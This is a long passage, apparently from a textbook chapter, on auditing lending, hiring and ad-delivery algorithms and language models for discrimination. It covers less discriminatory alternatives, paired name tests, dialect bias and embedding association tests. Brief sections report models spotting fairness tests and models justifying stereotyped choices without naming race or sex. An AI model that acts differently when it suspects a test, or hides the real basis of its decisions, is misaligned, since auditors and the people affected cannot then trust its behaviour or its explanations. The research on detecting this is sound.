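| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
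| Group A: wrongly approved | 10 | 5 |
| Group A: wrongly refused | 0 | 5 |
| Group B: wrongly approved | 0 | 5 |
| Group B: wrongly refused | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Selection rate, Group A | 70% | 60% |
| Selection rate, Group B | 50% | 60% |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The models are equally accurate overall and within each group, and they make the same number of wrongful approvals. The bank would have no business reason to prefer Model X, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might choose it by chance.

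*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) discusses cases where several models are equally accurate but differ in their predictions for individuals or in their overall properties. Developers can then pursue other goals, such as a smaller disparity, without giving up accuracy. But individual decisions also become harder to justify, because a person refused a loan under one model can ask why the bank did not use an equally accurate model that would have approved them.

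In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. If 70 of the 100 applicants in Group A would repay but only 50 of the 100 in Group B, a perfect model approves exactly those people, and the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Refusing one applicant from Group A who would repay, or approving one from Group B who would not, narrows the gap by a point and adds one error. Closing the gap takes 20 errors among 200 applicants, which leaves an accuracy of 90 per cent. So for any model that is at most 90 per cent accurate, there is in principle another that is at least as accurate and has no gap.

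Laufer and colleagues prove a general version in which a wrongful approval may cost more or less than a missed good applicant. They conclude that an unavoidable trade-off is a weak excuse for most real models, because such a trade-off arises only at very high accuracy. But the calculation assumes that someone knows who will repay, and they warn that a model with no gap may not be available or easy to find. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. A firm with complete information about the population could still efficiently find a model that comes very close to it.

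### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

In US law, a firm that shows a business need for its practice can still lose a disparate impact case if the person suing points to a less discriminatory alternative, one that would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. In lending, such alternatives still matter wherever disparate impact claims remain available after the end of the federal effects test.

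Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search for models with less disparity, using the US income data and the German credit data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, changing either the random seed or the sample of training records. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people and tested that version on another set. The table shows how the chosen version compared with the average of the 100 on the US income data. "Utility" is a score that rises when a model selects people who meet the target and falls when it selects people who do not.

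| Model | What varied | Change in parity gap (percentage points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest | Seed only | −0.6 | +0.013 |

With random forests, the search reduced the disparity by a point or less, without lowering utility. It produced no significant reduction on the German data, which contain far fewer people and already had little disparity. On these data, the chosen version was the best of the 100 on new people between 0.4 and 1.8 per cent of the time, about as often as one picked at random would be.

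Critics complain that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since one more model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for stopping. A firm decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth, and stops when the expected reduction from another model is worth less than the cost of training it. If training costs $500 and the firm values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it should stop once the expected reduction falls below 0.05 points. The firm cannot know the expected reduction exactly, but the paper's method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the firm could show to a court.

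On public credit and housing data, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. This shows only whether repeating the same training procedure is worthwhile. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a dispute could also be about the firm's choice of variables or its assumptions. The bank might need different inputs, and retraining on the old ones would not reveal that.

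*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether there is an alternative model that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair as the firm's model, and better in at least one of these respects. The test assumes that no such model exists and checks whether the data contradict this assumption. With limited data it may miss a real alternative, so passing the test does not prove that there is none.

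In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that choosing among equally good models will achieve as much as its supporters hope. They study the allocation of scarce resources, such as ten job openings for hundreds of applicants, and include a case study in healthcare. They blame weak methods for finding different models and the habit of always selecting the people with the lowest predicted risk. Every equally good model also rates some qualified people as risky, often because of wider social inequalities, so switching between those models cannot help them.

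### Why an output audit cannot run this search

An output audit can measure the gap between groups that a bank's model produces, but it cannot show whether an equally accurate model would have had a smaller gap. To find out, someone has to train an alternative model and check its accuracy, which requires applicants' files and their true outcomes. A log of the deployed model's decisions is a poor substitute because loans take years to repay and refused applicants have no repayment outcome.

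Laufer and colleagues use a deliberately absurd rule to show how misleading the available records can be. It approves everyone in the training data who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the training data and produces no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but no bank could use it. A court would therefore have to judge how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants. Laufer and colleagues would judge whether the firm did wrong using the data it had when it built the model. Otherwise a claimant could train many near-identical models and pick the one that happened to do best on later applicants. They note that claimants may struggle to develop an alternative unless they can get the firm's data through the courts.

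The provider already has the data and runs the training. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies in housing, employment and credit should therefore have a duty to search for less discriminatory models and use them. The results of the search would become part of the development records. When Laufer and colleagues varied only the random seed on the US income data, the version they picked had the smallest disparity on new people only 30 per cent of the time. A firm that searches honestly will often reject a model that later looks better, so an inspector who finds one in the records has only weak evidence of bad faith.

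### From small models to large ones

An auditor who has only the data and code may be able to estimate a range of likely disparities, but may not know where in that range the deployed model falls. The finished weights remove this uncertainty. Together with the cut-off, they determine the answers of a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input. The auditor still has to run the model on a relevant group of applicants to find the disparity, as the example of the bank's rule in two towns showed. If the provider retrains the model every few months, the result applies only to the version tested, even if the data and code have not changed.

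Most of these experiments used small models and tables of data about people, similar to those used in ordinary credit scoring. But the amount of variation may not be the same at a large bank. If the variation comes mainly from groups with few examples, as Ganesh and colleagues found, a lender with hundreds of thousands of files from every group should see less.

Ganesh and colleagues describe two earlier studies of language models. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch 25 times with different seeds and found that its fairness varied significantly. Soares and colleagues found that changing the seed could greatly alter the fairness of large language models, with no obvious relation to their size. Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the same application may get different answers even when the weights are fixed, and an auditor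 has to submit it several times.

Retraining a large language model from scratch is rarely practical. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 to train one model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A provider could more easily repeat only the last stage, which adapts a finished model to a task such as screening job applications, but that would miss the variation that Sellam and colleagues found by starting from scratch. Saving versions partway through training might miss it too, because the small networks in the 2023 experiments went through the same data 300 times, whereas a large language model typically sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

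## Paired tests: changing one characteristic and comparing the outputs

Paired tests require only black-box access to a large language model, so an auditor who cannot retrain the model can still run them, for instance by changing an applicant's name. Much of the evidence about discrimination by language models comes from such tests.

### Designing the test

The auditor first chooses a decision to test and the form of the answer, which may be a yes or no, a score, or a ranking of several people, and then writes the matched inputs. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. In the role of a hiring manager, the model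 read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the applicant a telephone interview.

Some researchers choose the names that signal a group most strongly. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tests 19 models using the 40 most distinctive first names for each of five ethnic groups. A model will probably detect the group from such names, but many real applicants have names that reveal less. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also controls the surname, giving men and women of the same racial group the same surname so that only the first name signals sex.

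An auditor can check whether a model recognises the characteristic being changed. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90 per cent of the answers matched what the researchers had intended. Without that check, a finding of no difference might mean only that the models did not infer race from the names.

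A version with no name is a useful control. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person. Comparing two names would have missed most of that effect.

Finally, the auditor has to allow for randomness in language models' answers. Gao and colleagues set the models' "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, while Gaebler and colleagues kept the default settings. In the *Supplemental Material* to the published article, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report that chance alone moved an applicant's rating by around half a point on a five-point scale in trial runs. They still expected to detect an average difference of 0.1 points, because such noise mostly averages out over thousands of ratings.

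### A worked example with 24,024 pairs

The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. It gave these answers:

| Answers to the two applicants in a pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer to both | 22,628 |
| Yes only to the applicant with the White name | 953 |
| Yes only to the applicant with the Black name | 443 |
| **Total** | **24,024** |

Pairs with the same answer affect both groups' selection rates equally, so the gap depends only on the 1,396 split pairs. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

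If race made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way. About 698 of the 1,396 split pairs would then go in each direction, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 37. The actual count in one direction was 953, which is 255 higher. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, is based on this reasoning. But the four pairs for one job are not fully independent, since some jobs may get a "yes" for almost anyone. Gao and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew random samples of whole job advertisements and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a likely range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

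For comparison, a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points. If GPT-3.5 Turbo invited 10 per cent of White applicants, its gap would give an impact ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. If it invited 80 per cent, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.97, which passes.

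The gap also does not show how often the name mattered. Swapping the name changed the answer in 5.8 per cent of pairs, sometimes in the Black applicant's favour. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it changed the answer in 15 per cent of pairs. If the changed answers favoured each group equally often, a model would have no gap, but many applicants could still object that their names had decided the outcome.

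### Which groups language models favour

None of the 13 newer models in the same study significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but this was not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The remaining four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023.

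Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite in a different kind of model. They tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. They added names to 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10 per cent of résumés closest to each description. The pool contained equal numbers from each group, so a neutral model should have selected them equally. Résumés with White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and those with Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men's names did better than Black men's names in all 27 comparisons. These percentages count significant differences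 but do not measure how large they were.

The choice of names influenced the result. Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore have been a preference for common names. Using equally rare names isolates race better, but the original comparison may be a better guide to what would happen to real applicants, because White applicants in the US tend to have more common names.

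The study of Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal has raised similar doubts. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that employers might have preferred familiar names, or guessed that the White applicants came from wealthier families. Names can also suggest age, since they go in and out of fashion. An employer who rejects Lakisha because her name suggests poverty has still treated her badly, but not quite for the reason the experiment was designed to measure.

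In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the applications of 801 people for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each file contained a résumé and a transcript of a video interview, and the researchers made eight versions of it, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models rated each version from 1 to 5. Most rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above White ones. In the later supplement, which covers 11 models, the resulting differences in hiring rates were a few percentage points. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly White district or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. They suspect that developers' attempts to correct biases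 late in training caused the differences, but they did not test this.

Race and sex can also interact. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, started with GPT alone and later extended the study to five models. They describe the larger study in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Instead of writing matched pairs, they generated about 361,000 résumés and assigned names, work experience, education and skills at random, so that each group had similar qualifications on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the résumés out of 100, with these differences from White men:

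| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 |

Black men scored 0.30 points below White men, but Black women scored 0.16 points above White women. With equal numbers of men and women, a test that compared applicants only by race would show Black applicants just 0.07 points behind. If an employer accepted applicants who scored 80 or more, as about 35 per cent did, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men below White men.

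### Why the results conflict

These studies used different models, and versions of the same model can differ, but that cannot be the whole explanation. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender biases, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

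Results also depend on the task. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked models for advice about a named person, for instance when negotiating to buy a car. Across 42 ways of wording the request, names associated with Black women led to the least favourable advice, although Black women had the highest scores in An and colleagues' study. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in health care.

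The rest of the prompt can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers and rated their interest in differently worded advertisements. When an advertisement used language that subtly discouraged some groups, the job-seekers described as Black were the least interested, averaging about 6.8 out of 10 for both sexes. A test with only neutral advertisements would not have shown this. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that adding realistic details to a hiring prompt could reveal biases that a simpler prompt had not.

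### Bias against dialects

When an employer deletes the name from an application, the applicant's way of writing remains. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models with short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English, without ever mentioning race. One version of the test used 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their standard English translations. In the other, the two sets of tweets also differed in content, as they would in real life. The two versions gave broadly similar results.

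The researchers asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to make predictions about the writer. The models associated the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases for the dialect and 62.1 per cent for standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases for the dialect and 22.8 per cent for standard English. These figures show that dialect affected the models' answers, but they do not predict a gap in real sentencing, because no court would decide a case on a single tweet.

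Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models were reacting to non-standard English in general. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern of stereotypes. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, but the words they associated most strongly with African American English were all negative. Training with human feedback had improved what the models wrote about race but had no clear effect on their reactions to dialect. A paired test that changes an explicit racial label could therefore show no bias, or even a preference for Black people, in a model that penalises the way many Black people write.

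In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against the dialect was larger when the models saw both tweets together than when they rated each one separately. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, which conflicts with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are more careful when race is explicit. However, Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect, not the speaker's race. They also retrained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not do so consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

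*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces the problem partly to training data. Filters remove much African American English, leaving it in as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. An inspector could measure that shortage in the development records, but would still need to test a particular model to find out whether it penalises the dialect.

### Effects of the test itself

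In Lukk's study of requests for charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Lukk suggested that the form of the question might explain some of the disagreement between studies. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and hospital triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field they combined 12 profiles with 40 names and asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people.

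Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, within the range of chance. Applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study. This difference may be a real but very small effect.

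A null result means little if the test could not have detected a difference. To check this, the researchers added known disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 places at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, though it could not distinguish the smaller estimate from zero. A larger sample of hiring rankings ruled out a penalty as big as the one in the aid study, but the lending and triage samples were too small to do so.

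These results do not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' findings. Both studies included the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. Vohra and Ravikiran's main estimates average five models, so a modest bias in one could go undetected.

Features of the test affected the results at least as much as race did. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking on average. An early analysis suggested that rewording the instructions disadvantaged Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the sample had mistakenly paired Black and White names with different applications, and correcting this reduced the effect to about 0.01 points.

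The models also identified obvious tests. When they received one application under four names, each suggesting a different race, they ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. But they also gave tied ranks when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how the models would treat race when applications also differ in other ways.

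The researchers therefore also hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then described the request as a fairness test in only 2 per cent of open-ended answers. When the models were given a list of possible purposes, the figure was 70 per cent, but it was 74 per cent for requests that contained no racial comparison, so the list had evidently suggested the answer. An auditor who submits matched résumés side by side may learn only that a model can spot identical résumés, but a disguised test needs many more applications to separate the effect of race from differences in quality.

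### Developers' tests and reasons that models leave out

Developers run their own tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic varied the age, race and sex of people in 70 kinds of decision, such as granting a loan or a visa. Anthropic's Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-White people but disadvantaged people over 60.

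Developers publish some bias results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes results on a set of questions called BBQ. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something discreditable, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know, and a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these ambiguous questions correctly. However, the questions are easy to recognise as a test, and declining to guess is a different skill from scoring two qualified applicants consistently, where the model has to give a number.

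OpenAI has tested a more ordinary situation, in which the chatbot knows its user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names. Overall, the quality of the answers did not differ between groups. Where the answers did differ, another language model classified fewer than 1 per cent of the differences as reflecting a harmful stereotype. This method measures how the chatbot treats its users, not how it would evaluate job applicants for an employer.

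Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it can still miss a bias. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions similar to those in BBQ, with weak evidence about each of two people. The models often chose the stereotyped answer and justified it with whichever evidence supported it, without mentioning race or sex. When the researchers swapped the evidence between the two people, a model could choose the same person again and justify the choice with the other evidence.

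*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically searches for characteristics that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasons. The software lists characteristics that might influence a decision, writes versions of each application with and without them, and compares the decisions. In tests on hiring, lending and university admissions, it found known biases involving race and sex, as well as effects of formal writing and fluency in Spanish that the researchers had not specified in advance.

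### Paired advertisements on live platforms

Researchers have also run paired tests on platforms that real people use. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's system selects which members see the ad. The selection depends on competing bids and the system's predictions of who will respond.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought Facebook advertisements with identical target audiences and changed only the content. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent White, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85 per cent female, and those for taxi companies an audience that was 75 per cent Black. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina voter records, which list it. They took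 White voters from some regions and Black voters from others so that they could estimate the racial split from Facebook's regional figures.

To find the cause, the researchers made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these advertisements to men and women in about the same proportions as the visible versions. Users could not see the pictures, so the platform's automatic analysis of the images must have influenced delivery. An inspector who read only the advertiser's targeting settings would have found them neutral.

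Lumber work and supermarket work require different skills, so some of the skew might reflect who was qualified. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for this by pairing jobs that require similar qualifications at companies with different proportions of women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose delivery workers include more women. Facebook showed the Instacart advertisement to a larger share of women. They found no significant skew on LinkedIn using the same method.

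In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), the same researchers compared public universities with for-profit colleges, some of which had a record of misleading students. Meta, Facebook's owner, showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to a larger share of Black users.

By then Meta had started to change its system under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. It introduced software that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the wider eligible audience, and adjusts later delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Meta later extended the software to job and credit advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the software reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget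 reached fewer people. The settlement set a standard for how evenly Meta distributed advertisements, and a platform could meet that standard by showing them to fewer people in the favoured group.

Unlike in most résumé tests, the platform in these experiments makes its usual decisions about real people, which is an advantage. But the auditor has less control. Other advertisers' bids change from hour to hour, so the auditor has to run both advertisements at the same time. An outsider can also seldom tell how much of a skew comes from the platform's predictions and how much from the price of reaching each group.

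### From matched pairs to real applicants

The difference between a model's outputs for matched inputs is distinct from the disparity that an employer's real applicants would experience. Gaebler and colleagues measured both. When they changed the names on the Texas applications, most models slightly favoured Black and Hispanic applicants. When they ran GPT-3.5 on the original applications, the disparity depended on the cut-off score. If the school district had hired only people who scored 5, the model would have selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, though with so few applicants this estimate was imprecise. With a cut-off of 4, it would have selected White applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the selection rates were almost equal.

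Real applicants also differ in experience, education and many other ways, and a paired test holds these constant. According to the supplement, nearly all the 11 models would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, although changing the names shifted hiring rates by only a few percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the four-fifths result would matter in a claim of disparate impact, while the effect of changing names is closer to evidence of disparate treatment.

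Paired tests that change only names also miss proxies, such as postcode in the bank's model, and written applications contain many. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the Texas files and trained a simple classifier to guess each applicant's race and sex from what remained. It did almost as well as with the full files. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) note in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that a model may ignore explicitly gendered words and still respond to others that imply gender.

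### Is it possible to change only a person's race?

Some critics argue that paired tests rest on a mistaken idea of race and sex. *Testing discrimination in practice* illustrates the difficulty with a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The researchers matched the testers by age, education and clothes, and gave them a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did. But the researchers did not try to match accents. If accent is part of what people understand as race, matching it would remove some of the discrimination the test is meant to find. The same could be true of clothes and behaviour, which the researchers did match.

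In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking about Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2018) objects to treating race as a separate trait that an experimenter can switch while everything else stays the same. On this view, race is a social category made up partly of the circumstances and meanings that the experimenter tries to hold constant. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to fairness tests for algorithms. An auditor might change the name from Susan to Steven on a résumé that mentions a five-year break to raise children. The other facts stay the same, but an employer may see a mother's break as normal and a father's as unusual, so the new résumé does not simply describe Susan as a man.

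The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2022) replies, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, that most such experiments change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than anyone's race, and measure how the decision-maker responds. This approach makes sense on any account of what race is. The reply works especially well for language models, because an auditor can replace one name with another and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Deciding which signals count as racial, and whether a response to accent or dialect is as wrong as a response to a name, still requires the social and moral judgments that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think a causal test cannot replace.

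As the textbook chapter explains, Kohler-Hausmann still thinks paired tests are valuable because they prompt a strong and valid moral intuition. Few people need a theory of race to see something wrong when an employer calls Emily and ignores Lakisha. According to the chapter, the car experiment can use closely matched testers or testers who bargain as they naturally would, and neither method is better. Close matching probably gives a minimum estimate of discrimination.

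The same chapter describes how to avoid the problem by changing the procedure instead of the person. For example, a journal could hide authors' names from reviewers for a random half of the papers it receives and compare how women's papers do in each half, without having to invent a male version of a female author. Gaebler and colleagues similarly compared GPT-3.5's outputs on the real Texas applications with and without names and other obvious signs of race and sex. The impact ratios changed relatively little, so hiding this information would have done little to reduce the disparities among those applicants.

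## Looking for bias inside language models

An auditor with white-box access can look for discrimination in a language model's internal activity as well as in its answers. As the model processes a text, each layer turns the words into long lists of numbers, and researchers can test whether those numbers contain information about race or sex, which they often do. A model needs information about sex to choose the right pronoun for Mary, but it may not use that information to score her job application. Even if it does, the effect may be too small to change whether she gets an interview. An auditor therefore has to establish separately that a model represents a characteristic, that the characteristic affects its decisions, and that people are worse off as a result.

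### Association tests on word embeddings

The early tests examined only representation. A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on a psychological test that measures how readily people pair concepts such as "male" and "career".

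The test uses four lists of words, which might be stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs, male words and female words. For each job, the researcher measures the average similarity between its numbers and those of the male words, then subtracts its average similarity to the female words. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, its score is +0.10. If "nurse" has 0.15 and 0.35, its score is −0.20. The gap between the two scores is 0.30, and it would be zero if both jobs were equally close to the male and female words. The full test averages the scores for each list of jobs and divides the gap between the averages by the spread of the scores, so that researchers can compare results from different lists.

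An inspector could not always predict such associations from the training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested a language model trained on hospital notes by varying the patient's race and sex in 98 clinical sentences and recording how the model's word predictions changed. In 65.6 per cent of the significant findings, the model's associations contradicted the pattern in the notes. For Black patients, the figure was 80 per cent. The paper attributes this to the model itself, but ClinicalBERT was built on an earlier model whose general training text could also have contributed.

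### Do these associations predict biased decisions?

Researchers soon began using WEAT to judge whether they had removed bias from an embedding. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers from that year that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no research showing that a lower score made the finished software fairer, so they tested whether it did.

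The researchers made embeddings more or less biased on purpose, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They then used each version to build programs that worked out which person a pronoun referred to, or that detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. A biased pronoun program makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a physician than when "he" does.

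Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in every setting. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in the pronoun task with word2vec, a common type of embedding, but it disappeared with fastText, another type. In English hate speech detection, one measure of bias rose with the WEAT score when the researchers had moved the words, but fell as the score rose when they had changed the training text. In an existing Spanish translation of the word lists, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, which made the results misleading, so the researchers had to write new lists.

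Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, questioned whether this had been a fair comparison. The standard WEAT word lists contrast careers with family, or mathematics with art, while the pronoun task is about particular jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, using the jobs and pronouns from the task itself both to alter the embeddings and to calculate the WEAT score. The correlations with bias in the pronoun task were between 0.83 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. For hate speech, matching the words helped little, and no correlation was above 0.33.

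Even the high correlations would not let an auditor conclude that a particular model is unbiased. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about ten points in the pronoun program's accuracy score.

Modern language models complicate the test because the numbers representing a word depend on the sentence around it. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared internal and application measures across 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, to see whether models whose internal scores differed more between groups also treated the groups more unequally in use. Few of the positive correlations were statistically significant, and some correlations were negative. They then adjusted one internal measure, an association test adapted to such models, by replacing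 its pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones to match the applications. The table shows the correlations before and after this change.

| Application | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of the model's own writing | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

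Matching the words raised most of the correlations, but many were still not significant. The 0.91 figure is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out several of the 19 models, which could not do the writing task.

Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal measures closely tracked bias in a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, while others tracked it only weakly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications. When the researchers calculated it on a different dataset from the one used to test the application, it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation. An auditor can therefore trust an internal score only after matching it to the application, and must test the application's outputs to know whether the match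 has worked. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

### Changing a concept inside the model

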